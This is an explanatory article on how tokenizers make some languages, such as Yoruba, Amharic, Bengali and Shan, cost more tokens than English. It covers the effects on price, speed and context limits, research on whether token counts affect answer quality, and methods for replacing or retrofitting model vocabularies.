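Yoruba spelling distinguishes words with dots under some letters and accents that indicate tone. For example, ọwọ́ means "hand", ọwọ̀ "broom" and ọ̀wọ̀ "respect". According to *Yo-ByT5* (2026), which presents a model for restoring missing marks, 85% of the words in one Yoruba corpus have dots or accents. In UTF-8, ọ takes three bytes and the accent above it takes two more, so ọ́ takes five bytes where a plain "o" takes one.

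Unicode has no single character for ọ́, so software has to build it from ọ and a separate accent, as Túbòsún (2026) explains in *Yorùbá in Unicode*. Vietnamese letters with two marks, such as ộ, do have single characters, because Unicode included them before it froze the list of combinations that its standard form of text can use. The freeze keeps text in this form valid in later versions, but it came before ọ́ had a single character. Yoruba's disadvantage is therefore a result of timing and a clear case of path dependence.

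BPE can easily make up for a missing character by joining ọ and its accent in one merge, but the pair is probably too rare in the sample. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) notes that online Yoruba articles, including BBC news, often leave out the marks, as do people on social media. A tokenizer built from such text learns "owo" as one token but splits ọwọ́ into several. Túbòsún suspects that decades of difficulty typing and displaying the marks encouraged writers to drop them, but acknowledges that the effect is hard to measure.

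Yoruba speakers can therefore reduce their token count by writing without marks, but then the words for "hand", "broom" and "respect" look the same, so the premium falls mainly on people who spell correctly. It is uncertain how much of the premium comes from the marks. Vietnamese has even more marks and a premium of only 1.50 on the same vocabulary, but it also has a single character for each marked letter and far more text online, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two advantages.

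### Why Chinese can cost less than English

Chinese has the opposite combination, an unfamiliar script and a low premium. On Câmara's text, it takes 1.70 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's 2023 vocabulary but only 0.84 times as many with the vocabulary of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) found the same reversal in descriptions of software problems, where Chinese took 15% more tokens than English with OpenAI's 2023 vocabulary and about 8% fewer with a tokenizer from the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The paper concludes that the vocabulary determines which language takes fewer tokens.

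The Chinese writing system, however, helps keep token counts down because each character carries a lot of meaning. Jang and colleagues found that Chinese and Korean need less than half as many characters as Tamil and Georgian for the same content. Chinese also has no spaces between words, so BPE can merge characters across word boundaries.

Comparing tokens per character overstates the disadvantage of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in many languages, reports that these three use 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English, but warns that the ratio is much lower for the same content.

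These advantages require a large vocabulary. Chinese has thousands of characters in everyday use, and BPE needs separate merges for each one before it can start building words. With small vocabularies, Chinese was among the languages that needed the most tokens in Arnett and colleagues' experiment, even with a dedicated tokenizer. Chinese developers have been willing to devote many vocabulary entries to the language. *Tokka-Bench* found that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used 42,000 different tokens to encode two megabytes of Chinese, almost as many as in GPT-2's entire vocabulary.

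Writing Chinese in Latin letters would not reduce the number of tokens it needs on a standard tokenizer. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (2026) compared ordinary Chinese text with the same text in pinyin, the official Latin spelling, each with its own 64,000-entry tokenizer. Pinyin with tone marks needed about 10% more tokens. But pinyin needed fewer tokens when the tokenizers were built from whole characters and whole pinyin syllables instead of bytes.

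## What extra tokens cost users, and whether they make models worse

AI companies charge developers by the token and limit the length of a conversation in tokens, and their models write answers one token at a time. A high token premium therefore raises bills, leaves less room for text and slows answers. It may also make the answers worse, but that is much harder to establish because the languages with the highest premiums usually also have little text for a model to learn from.

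### Price, context and speed

French is a convenient example because Serval used Anthropic's token-counting service to count the tokens in English news sentences and their French translations on the current Claude tokenizer. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table assumes that Fable 5.2 has the same tokenizer as Fable 5.1, which Serval measured. It uses the context window of up to a million input tokens and the speed of 52.8 output tokens per second that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports for a sister model, Claude Opus 5.

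| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the news sentences | 84,000 | 122,000 |
| Cost of having the model read them | $0.67 | $0.98 |
| Cost of having the model write them | $3.36 | $4.88 |
| Time to write them | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Room in the window, in English tokens' worth of content | 1,000,000 | 690,000 |

For a short question, the extra time and money hardly matter. An answer of 500 tokens in English takes about 9 seconds to generate, and its French equivalent takes about 14. At GPT-4o's May 2026 price, Roy and colleagues put the extra input cost of Bengali at 7 cents per 1,000 short requests.

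The problem is much bigger for Amharic, which has a premium of 5.91 on OpenAI's 2024 vocabulary. An answer that takes 10 seconds in English takes about a minute in Amharic. A window of 128,000 tokens holds as much Amharic text as about 22,000 tokens of English, so a program that gives the model reference documents with each question can include about a sixth as many as it could in English.

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, gives a higher figure for Amharic, 7.36, on the same vocabulary and similar text. The method probably explains the difference. Somide divides tokens by words and compares the result with English, which works only if both languages need the same number of words to say the same thing. Amharic needs fewer because each word carries more meaning, so the method overstates how many extra tokens it uses. Somide's figures are still useful for comparing tokenizers on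 one language, because the number of words stays the same from one tokenizer to another.

### A long session with an agent

The extra cost grows faster when a model works as an agent on a task that takes many turns, because many programs resend the whole history at every turn. If each turn adds 5,000 tokens, turn n sends 5,000 × n tokens, and the total after n turns is 5,000 × n(n + 1)/2. Doubling the number of turns therefore roughly quadruples both the bill and the difference in cost between two languages.

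Serval simulated such a session at the prices of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which charges $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Each turn adds 5,000 tokens in English and 7,050 in French, a premium of 1.41. The French prompt passes 200,000 tokens at turn 29, and the English one does so at turn 41. In between, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one, because the prompt is 1.41 times as long and every token in it costs twice as much. The running totals follow from the prices:

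| After turn | English | French | Extra cost of French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | $4.06 | $5.72 | 41% |
| 40 | $8.20 | $17.40 | 112% |
| 80 | $56.60 | $85.64 | 51% |

A model with a window of 128,000 tokens would run out of room at turn 19 in French and turn 26 in English.

The gap will often be smaller in real sessions. Serval assumed no caching, where the provider stores the repeated part of a prompt and charges much less to reuse it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price. Caching lowers both bills, which also shrinks the dollar difference between them. Some companies also charge the same rate for long prompts as for short ones. Much of what an agent reads is code or program output, which takes the same number of tokens whatever language the user speaks.

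### Why prices per token mislead

In June 2026, GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens, according to Gizmodo. Fable 5.2's price of $8 is 1.6 times as high, but the difference in cost for the same text is larger because Claude's vocabulary splits it into more tokens. Serval's English sentences take about 52,000 tokens with OpenAI's vocabulary and 84,000 with Claude's, so reading them costs 26 cents with GPT-5.5 and 67 cents with Fable 5.2, or 2.6 times as much. The French translation costs 35 and 98 cents, a ratio of 2.8.

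Context windows and speeds measured in tokens also can't be compared directly across models. A million Claude tokens hold about as much English as 620,000 OpenAI tokens, and a model that writes more tokens per second may still take longer to finish a page.

Premiums are also a poor guide to prices across companies. French has a lower premium on Claude than on Llama 3, yet the same French text takes about 45% more tokens on Claude. Serval recommends comparing prices per document. That comparison still leaves out quality, and a better model may need fewer attempts.

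### Do high premiums go with worse answers?

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, covering five subjects from elementary mathematics to international law. On average, the models scored 30 percentage points lower in these languages than in English. For the ten models whose tokenizers they could examine, the researchers compared accuracy with fertility, the average number of tokens per word. They fitted a straight line for each model and subject, giving 50 lines in all.

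Every line slopes downwards. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, for example, the line is

accuracy = 0.953 − 0.185 × tokens per word,

which predicts a score of 58% for a language with two tokens per word and 40% for one with three. Of the 50 slopes, 24 were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after a correction for running so many tests. In questions about global facts, none did.

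All fifty slopes are negative, but this is weaker evidence than fifty independent results would be, because all the models answered the same questions in the same languages. A single language with high fertility (many tokens per word) and poor results can make many of the slopes more negative. Lundin and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of tokenization from that of the amount of training text. A language with little text online would tend to have both high fertility and low accuracy even if high fertility did no harm.

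Their results hint that much of the gap has causes other than the tokenizer. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models use the same tokenizer, but R1 has extra training in reasoning. V3 scored 34 points lower in African languages than in English, and R1 only 23 points lower. So about a third of the gap disappeared without any change to the tokenizer.

Somide found no relationship between token premiums and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 would mean that accuracy fell in a straight line as premiums rose. Amharic had by far the highest premium and an average score of 59%. Wolof, a language of Senegal written in Latin letters, had one of the lowest premiums but scored only 37%. Swahili had almost the same premium and scored 74%. Somide attributes such differences to the amount of training text.

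This conflicts with *The Token Tax* less than it seems to. Lundin and colleagues found negative slopes for GPT-4o in all five subjects, but none remained significant after the correction. With only 15 languages, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation also doesn't support Somide's conclusion that developers can choose the cheapest tokenizer without losing quality. A developer who wants another tokenizer has to use the model that comes with it, and comparing languages within GPT-4o doesn't show how good that other model is.

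In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) measured 24 tokenizers on 15 languages and compared the results with benchmark scores. For 22 models tested in English, no measure of the tokenizer predicted the score. Chiu suspects that English tokenization varies too little between models for an effect to appear. But in a second comparison, of seven models in 11 languages, the best predictor of the score was the share of words that the tokenizer keeps whole. An increase of one standard deviation in this share went with a score 5.7 points higher.

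Chiu then adjusted for the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, as a stand-in for the amount of training text. The effect of whole words fell to 4.3 points but remained clear. Tokens per word, the measure that Lundin and colleagues used, no longer had a significant effect. Chiu calls the adjustment coarse. Models also learn from web pages, books and code, in proportions that developers rarely publish, so article counts may not closely reflect the amount of training text.

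Chiu also compared five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that share a tokenizer and a training mixture. A tenfold increase in size raised the score by 34.9 points in English but only 25.8 in Hindi, and languages in which the tokenizer kept more words whole generally gained more. But the comparison cannot show whether tokenization caused the difference, because Hindi had both worse tokenization and, almost certainly, less training text than English at every size.

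### The case for scarce data

Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, make the most detailed case that data explains the gap. They compared agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, which build long words from many separate parts, with fusional languages, which often express several grammatical features in one ending. They classed English as fusional. Earlier work had found that models predict agglutinative languages less well, and Arnett and Bergen confirmed this on nearly 2,000 small models, each trained on one language. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next token.

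Arnett and Bergen tested poor tokenization as one explanation for why language models do worse on agglutinative languages. These languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same sentences, and the number of tokens did not predict a model's perplexity. The researchers then looked at a second set of models, whose training text was scaled by how many bytes each language needs. If a language needed three times as many bytes as English for the same content, its model got three times as many bytes of text. Agglutinative languages still had higher perplexity, 144 against 133, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen conclude that unequal amounts of data account for most of the gap.

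Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, reply that the gap could have narrowed because the second set of models covered different languages, had larger vocabularies or used different tokenizers. Only three languages appeared in all the tests. If there were no real difference, a gap as large as the remaining one would still turn up about once in 13 repetitions, which does little to show that the difference has gone.

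They also object to comparing perplexity between languages at all. A Spanish sentence can have two equally good English translations, one easier to predict than the other, so the choice of translation may decide which language looks harder to predict.

These objections weaken the conclusion about data but don't show that tokenization is to blame. Arnett and Bergen's finding on token counts is also limited, because each of their tokenizers served a single language and token counts therefore differed much less than they do when Amharic shares a vocabulary with English. An effect too small to notice when token counts differ by 3.5% could still be serious when they differ by 500%.

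### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can isolate the tokenizer's effect by training several models on the same text, each with a different tokenizer. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) did this on English web text with six existing tokenizers and two model sizes, about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In English, the choice of tokenizer made little difference. The larger models averaged between 54.7% and 56.3% on reasoning questions, and no tokenizer was consistently best at both sizes.

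The researchers then trained the models further to translate between English and Czech, German, Russian and Chinese. This time the differences were large and mostly consistent across the two model sizes. The table shows the error score averaged over all the languages for four of the tokenizers (lower is better).

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 (built for 23 languages) | 256,000 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
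| Phi-3-mini | 32,000 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 14.5 | 9.6 |

The model with the Aya tokenizer translated better than the one with GPT-2's tokenizer, even though the GPT-2 tokenizer was paired with a model that had about five times as many parameters. Both models were trained on the same text, so a shortage of training text cannot explain the difference. The number of tokens is probably not the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini's tokenizer, which has a small, English-centred vocabulary, did better than GPT-4's.

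It is unclear how far the result applies to current models. Lotz and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Aya's large vocabulary also added parameters, which gave its smaller model an advantage. The gap between the best and worst tokenizers fell from 5.8 points in the smaller models to 2.8 in the larger ones. Today's leading models are far larger and are trained on much more text in other languages, so a poor tokenizer may hurt them less.

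To isolate the effect of data, Poelman and colleagues propose training pairs of models with the same language, tokenizer, architecture and test, but different amounts of text. Varying the tokenizer as well would be better still. For Bengali, that would mean training two models with an English-centred tokenizer and two with a multilingual one, giving one model in each pair a little Bengali text and the other a lot. If the English-centred tokenizer did badly only when text was scarce, more text would be enough to close the gap. If it did badly in both cases, Bengali would need a new vocabulary too.

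Such an experiment has to give every model the same text rather than the same number of tokens. With a premium of 4.5, a billion tokens of Bengali contain about as much content as 220 million tokens of English. A developer who trains on a fixed number of tokens would therefore show the model less Bengali text because of the tokenizer. This matters less for languages with so little text that developers use all they can find.

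Tokenizers probably affect quality outside English, but a shortage of training text looks like the larger cause of weaker answers in most languages. It is hard to explain the contrast between Wolof and Swahili, or R1's improvement over V3, by tokens. A better tokenizer would save Amharic speakers money and time, but it is still unclear how much it would improve the answers they get.

Doubling the tokens normally also doubles the cost of training a model, roughly. Lundin and colleagues estimate that it quadruples the cost, which is too high. Developers normally train on passages of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens means twice as many passages. Within a single passage, doubling the tokens does quadruple the computation that relates every token to every other, but as Serval notes, this is only one part of the total.

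### What falling prices change

Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less. That cut lowered the cost of reading Serval's sentences from 84 to 67 cents in English and from $1.22 to 98 cents in French. The difference shrank from 38 cents to about 30, but French still costs 45% more than English, and more than English did before the cut.

Lower prices reduce the bill in every language, but only a change of tokenizer narrows the relative gap between languages. Somide estimates that moving a service in N'Ko, a West African alphabet, from OpenAI's model to Google's cheaper Gemma 4 would cut the bill by 89%, yet N'Ko would still need almost nine times as many tokens per word as English. The same move would reduce Amharic's ratio from 7.36 to 2.47, because Gemma 4's vocabulary covers Amharic's script much better.

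For short questions, this price gap may soon be too small to matter. Seven cents per 1,000 requests is a small barrier even in a poor country, and people with a flat subscription are not charged per token. But cheaper tokens encourage people to use more of them. In Serval's simulated session, the French speaker has paid $29 extra by turn 80, and a 90% price cut would still leave a $2.90 gap for a single task.

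Limits on response speed and context window size, which price cuts don't affect, are easing too. A million-token window can hold as much text in Amharic as about 170,000 tokens hold in English, which is more than an English speaker could fit into a 128,000-token window. Amharic still needs just as many tokens relative to English, but fewer tasks run into the limit.

The cheapest option can also have the highest token premium. A school with a poor internet connection might prefer a small open model that runs on its own computers with no per-token fee. But if it taught in Bengali and chose Qwen 2.5 or Mistral 7B, where Bengali's premium is about three times as high as on GPT-4o, it would wait longer for each answer and have less room in the context window for lessons and examples.

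Exchange rates can also cancel a price cut, because the companies charge in dollars. Somide notes that a dollar cost about 900 Nigerian naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026. Over that period, the dollar price of a token had to fall by a third to keep its price in naira the same.

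## What it takes to change a tokenizer

A developer starting a new model can give it any vocabulary, and the main difficulty is dividing the entries between languages. Changing the vocabulary of a trained model is harder, because the model has already learned what each token means. A developer can also drop the fixed vocabulary and have the model process text as bytes, but this makes the model slower. Researchers have made all three options easier since 2023, but many developers still copy an existing tokenizer.

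### A new vocabulary for a new model

Developers replace vocabularies between model generations. OpenAI's grew from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 100,000 in GPT-4 and 200,000 in GPT-4o. Mistral's grew from about 32,000 to 131,000. Serval found that the premium for French fell from about 1.57 with Claude Haiku 4.5's vocabulary to 1.45 with that of the fifth generation of Claude models. Building a vocabulary mostly means counting pairs of adjacent tokens in a sample of text, so it takes very little compute compared with pretraining.

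But a new model doesn't always have a new vocabulary. Serval got identical token counts from Mistral's Nemo model, released in 2024, and from the company's current models, so Khmer's premium of 14.32 has stayed the same across several releases. DeepSeek's V3 and V4 also gave the same counts as each other.

A modest change in a tokenizer's training sample can make a large difference. Serval built tokenizers with 50,000 entries each from 48 million bytes of European Parliament debates, varying only the share of French and English. With no French in the sample, a separate set of 1,000 translated sentences needed 1.81 to 1.83 times as many tokens in French as in English. With 25% French, the ratio was 1.17. Raising the share from 25% to 75% cut the French count by only 2.3% and raised the English count by 3.8%, which brings the ratio to about 1.10. The ratio could fall as low as 0.74, but only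 because English needed many more tokens.

The first 25% of French helps so much because BPE merges the most frequent pairs first. In a sample that is a quarter French, a common French word still occurs more often than a rare English one, so it gets a token. Larger shares mostly add tokens for rarer French words.

These tokenizers had to cover only two languages that share an alphabet, whereas a commercial vocabulary has to cover dozens of languages and computer code. Specialising can make a tokenizer less efficient for other languages. Serval's own French tokenizer, which is the same size as Mistral's, needs 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's for French and 3.7% fewer for English, but 30% more for Spanish, 38% more for German and about twice as many for Chinese.

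Developers can also change the merging rule. Parity-aware BPE favours languages that the vocabulary so far compresses poorly. In the earlier example of nine "hello"s and one नमस्ते, ordinary BPE uses its first four merges on "hello" and leaves the Hindi word at 18 tokens. Suppose the rule instead gives each merge to the language whose greeting currently takes more tokens. After four merges, नमस्ते takes 10 tokens and "hello" still takes five. The ratio of Hindi to English tokens falls from 18 to 2, but the whole sample now takes 55 tokens instead of 27. This sample exaggerates the loss in overall compression, since a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of merges to share out, but the same kind of trade-off remains.

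A larger vocabulary reduces the competition between languages for entries. *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All* (Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues, 2026) compared vocabularies built for each of three language groups, such as European languages, with a broad vocabulary built for 62 languages, using models of 3.3 billion parameters. At 100,000 and 175,000 entries, the European model did worse in its main languages with the broad vocabulary than with the specialised one, but at 250,000 it did slightly better. At that size, the broad vocabulary lowered scores across the three groups by at most 1.6 percentage points on a reading test in the main languages, and by less than one point on English tasks.

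Large vocabularies are a heavier burden for small models. A model that runs on a phone has to read its whole output table from memory for every token it generates, so its developers have a good reason to keep the vocabulary small. In the largest models, the table is a small part of the model.

### Why a trained model depends on its vocabulary

A model reads token t as e_t, the token's row in its table of learned numbers. Most models have a second table, the output table, for writing. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and gives each token the score

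score(t) = u_t · h,

where u_t is the token's row in the output table and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Some models use one table for both purposes.

Serval added 24,269 French tokens to the Qwen3 tokenizer. In a model whose rows have 4,096 numbers, that would add 24,269 × 4,096, or about 99 million, untrained numbers to each table. If these were random, the model would receive noise in place of the fragments it had learned, and it would have no sensible basis for choosing when to produce the new tokens.

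In Serval's case the gain would also have been modest. In what Serval calls a simple implementation, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43, which means 8% fewer French tokens. One possible reason is that a tokenizer applies its old merges first, and these can split a French word in places that don't fit the new tokens.

### Finding starting values

The simplest remedy is to start each new token at the average of its old pieces. If the old tokenizer splits a word into N tokens t₁ to t_N, its new row is

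e_new = (e_t₁ + … + e_t_N) ÷ N.

Churchill and Skiena added whole characters to the vocabulary of Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model without training it further. A Bengali letter, for example, became one token instead of two or three. They compared the model's final internal state for the same sentences before and after the change. The average similarity over 12 languages was 0.81, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction. It was 0.98 for traditional Chinese but only 0.62 for Amharic. Churchill and Skiena warn that such scores mean little in isolation, and they did not test the altered model on any task.

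They also point out a problem they call vote-splitting. Suppose the model used to give the first byte of the right Bengali letter a probability of 60% and a wrong token 40%. After the change, it might give 35% to the byte and 25% to the new token for the whole letter. The wrong token, still at 40%, would then be the most likely choice. Using the new tokens only for reading would avoid this, but the model would write Bengali as slowly as before.

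The model's own processing can provide better starting values. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found in *Defragmenting Language Models* that models assemble fragments into words as text passes through their layers. In one example, the tokenizer cut the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model had formed "Lay" by the first layer and the whole name by the fifth. Their method takes the internal state from the point where the word is complete and converts it into a row for the table.

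For several languages in non-Latin scripts, this method scored about 20 points higher than simpler ways of choosing the rows. It also required only a small collection of ordinary text and trained only the two tables. This could matter a great deal for Odia, an Indian language. Qwen3 officially supports Odia, but its tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for it as for English. The tests covered topic classification and reading comprehension, so it is less clear how well the altered models write.

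Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024), in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, went further and trained a second network to predict the rows for any tokenizer. They tested it on XLM-R, an older multilingual model, by swapping in a separate tokenizer for each of 13 languages. Average accuracy on a language-understanding test fell from 72.6% to 71.2%, compared with 68.6% for the best earlier method, and the model ran more than 16% faster. With Mistral 7B, the method came within about 3% of the original model's accuracy on programming tasks. Further training on less than a billion tokens closed the remaining gap, while earlier work had typically needed hundreds of billions.

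Starting values may matter less once further training begins. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) notes earlier evidence that the ranking of methods can change after even brief training. Simple averaging is also good enough for some large projects. *BuzzASR* (2026) describes more than 100 single-language versions of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, each with its own tokenizer. Each version copies the rows for tokens that Whisper already had and uses averages for the rest.

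### A retrofit at full scale

The American company Liquid AI has published the most detailed account of such a change in a commercial model. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company doubled an 8-billion-parameter model's vocabulary from about 65,000 tokens to 128,000. The model was designed to run on users' own devices and had already trained on 35 trillion tokens. Its original tokenizer favoured English, code and seven other languages, and split Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese text into small pieces.

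The company kept the old merges and continued the merging procedure on multilingual text. Every new token was therefore an exact combination of old ones, so averaging was straightforward. Of the 64,400 old tokens, 63,151 kept their learned rows. Training then had two stages:

1. For 600 billion tokens, only the new rows changed. The swap had cost the model 5.8 points on an average of benchmarks, and this stage recovered 4.8 of them.
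2. For another 400 billion tokens, the whole model trained on a balanced mixture of languages. It then matched or exceeded its old scores.

Training everything at once instead of in stages damaged abilities the model already had. Using a mostly English training mixture in the second stage left multiple-choice scores intact but made the model worse at tasks that required writing. After the change, Hindi took 2.4 times fewer tokens than before, Vietnamese 2.6 times fewer and Thai 4.0 times fewer, while English took about the same number. Allowing for the slightly longer time each token takes with the bigger table, Smith and colleagues estimate that the model writes these languages 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast.

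The retraining took a trillion tokens, under 3% of what the model had already seen but more than three times as many as GPT-3's whole training run. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing one later, so the retraining used at most as much computation as processing 3 trillion tokens. Hindi text now takes 58% fewer tokens. By a rough estimate, if Hindi were the only language to benefit, the model would save that much computation after handling text that would have taken about 5 trillion tokens with the old vocabulary. At 10,000 of those tokens a day each, 1.4 million people would reach that total in a year.

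That is realistic for Hindi but not for Shan, unless Shan shares a retrofit with bigger languages. Because the model runs on users' devices, they are the ones who save computation, and Liquid AI benefits only if faster performance in Hindi brings it more customers.

### Planning ahead or repairing later

Abagyan and colleagues tested whether it is better to choose a broad vocabulary from the start. They gave models trained mainly on European languages the same further training, which included ten Asian, Middle Eastern and Indian languages. A judging model then compared each model's answers in these ten languages with reference answers. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

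| How the model got its vocabulary | Win rate in the added languages |
|---|---|
| Built for European languages and kept | 17.6% |
| Replaced after pretraining, new rows random | about 2% |
| Replaced after pretraining, new rows set to an average | 30.4% |
| Broad from the start, no pretraining text in the added languages | about 30% |
| Broad from the start, 5% of pretraining text in the added languages | 37.4% |

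The researchers conclude that starting with a broad vocabulary works better than replacing the vocabulary later, by 37.4% to 30.4%. But the model that started with the broad vocabulary had also been trained on some text in the added languages during pretraining. Without that text, it did about as well as the model with the replaced vocabulary. So the advantage seems to come more from the text than from when the vocabulary was introduced. This is encouraging for replacing tokenizers in existing models, although the evidence comes from one set of fairly small models.

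Planning ahead with a broad vocabulary saved a lot of training. The model with that vocabulary needed 300 steps to do as well in the added languages as the model with the European vocabulary did after 2,500. The broad vocabulary helped much less with languages it had left out, such as Sinhala and Kazakh, where the average gain was two points.

### Doing without a vocabulary

The vocabulary of a model that reads bytes covers every language, but the model has to process longer sequences. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compared models trained from scratch and found that byte models predicted text better than token-based models with the same number of parameters, but worse when both used the same amount of training computation.

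Several designs shorten the sequence inside the model. A small network groups the bytes into chunks, often called patches, and the large main network runs once per chunk. The Byte Latent Transformer starts a new chunk where the next byte is hard to predict, while H-Net learns where to put the boundaries. *Bolmo* (2025) showed that developers can convert an existing model to this form and that the converted model remains competitive on standard benchmarks. The conversion took about 49 billion tokens of training.

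Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, used no chunks at all. They cut the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384 and left everything else in place. This was possible because a byte-level BPE vocabulary already contains all 256 bytes, so the rows for those bytes needed no new starting values. The cut removed 2.5 billion of the model's 26.9 billion language parameters. They then trained the model to read and write in bytes, using dictionary entries, Wikipedia articles and conversations it had generated itself. The table gives scores without extended reasoning.

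| Test | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| University-level questions (MMLU-Pro) | 79.4 | 78.1 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 76.2 |
| Chinese examination questions (C-Eval) | 88.1 | 83.4 |
| Spelling and editing English words (CUTE) | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| Choosing a Chinese character that sounds the same | 96.5 | 57.5 |

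The byte version is better at spelling because it processes each letter separately. But it lost some information about Chinese characters, each of which it now processes as three separate bytes. English prediction returned to its original level after 100 training steps, while Chinese prediction took nearly the whole run of more than 8,000 steps. Converting a model to bytes can thus be much easier for English than for another language the model already handled well.

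Training took about 1,430 hours of Nvidia H200 chip time, and generating the data took roughly 2,190 more. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that comes to about $11,000, which a university or a small company could afford. The bigger drawback is that, once trained, the byte version writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed on the same chip. It can draft several bytes at once to recover some of the speed, but this needs more memory. Zhang and colleagues tested only English and Chinese, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a language with little text.

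### UTF-8's unequal lengths return

Languages would still be unequal if models read bytes, because the same content takes more UTF-8 bytes in some languages than in others. Arnett and colleagues point out that the token premium of a pure byte model is the ratio of bytes, which is 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan. Shan's premium would be less than half the 8.10 it has on OpenAI's 2024 vocabulary, but only because the English text gets longer. At 4.35 bytes per token, the English average on Qwen3.8, an English passage of 100 tokens is about 435 bytes long. The same passage in Shan would go from about 810 tokens to about 1,700 bytes, so Shan speakers would wait longer than before, even though their wait would shrink relative to that of English speakers.

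Researchers have proposed two ways to even out the lengths of tokenized text across languages. MYTE uses spare byte values to represent meaningful parts of words, but someone must first compile a list of those parts for each language. MAGNET uses a separate component for each script to divide text into chunks that carry similar amounts of content in different languages.

Chunking in general should help, since the first two bytes of a Burmese letter hardly vary and seldom need a chunk of their own. But a network trained on little Burmese will often predict the third byte, which identifies the letter, poorly, and may cut the text into too many chunks. The language mix of the training text would then matter again, through its effect on the chunking network instead of the vocabulary. Alqahtani and colleagues argue more generally that reading bytes moves the design problem elsewhere without removing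 it.

Using bytes doesn't solve the problem of rare characters either. As van der Goot notes, a model can read a character that wasn't in its training data, but the character's last byte gives only its position in a list, not its meaning or sound.

### Copied tokenizers

Developers often copy an existing tokenizer, even though there are many ways to build or repair one. Van der Goot examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November 2025 and found only 255 distinct tokenizers. Some of this duplication is harmless, because the list includes different sizes and versions of the same model. But developers also copy parts of the design without much thought.

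The clearest example is a splitting rule for English contractions. Before BPE begins, the rule cuts off endings such as 's, 't, 're and 'll, so "we'll" becomes "we" and "'ll". About nine in ten of the 180 byte-level BPE tokenizers in the sample have this rule, whatever languages they serve. The rule isn't useful even for English, because the same tokenizers already split text at punctuation. Its main effect is an occasional mistake, such as cutting "e'mail" into "e", "'m" and "ail".

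BPE's dominance is also partly the result of earlier choices. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) attributes it to fast software, its default status in popular training tools, and the influence of GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral.

A model that copies another model's vocabulary also inherits its premiums, as Churchill and Skiena's measurements show. OLMo 2, from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary based on the one OpenAI built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama 3's vocabulary has the same base, plus Meta's additions.

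| Language | OpenAI 2023 | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.47 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 4.83 | 4.83 | 2.56 |
| Bengali | 5.89 | 5.89 | 5.85 |
| Telugu | 8.44 | 8.44 | 8.44 |
| Shan | 15.33 | 15.33 | 15.13 |

Meta's additions nearly halved the premium for Hindi but barely changed it for Bengali and did not change it for Telugu. Bengali and Telugu together have more than 300 million speakers. OpenAI switched to a new vocabulary in 2024 that reduced Telugu's premium to 1.96, but the older premium remains in models that other organisations built.

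### What national models inherit

Governments and companies in many countries now announce national language models. Câmara argues that most of those outside the United States and China are fine-tuned versions of a few existing model families, and that they inherit the original model's tokenizer, most of its knowledge, its cultural assumptions, any training text it has memorised and its licence terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires the names of models built on it to begin with "Llama".

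Fine-tuning easily changes a model's style, but it adds new facts slowly and can make the model hallucinate more. A Telugu assistant fine-tuned from Llama 3 might be fluent, polite and well informed about local holidays, but still need more than eight times as many tokens as an English one, because it would still use a vocabulary that OpenAI assembled for another model.

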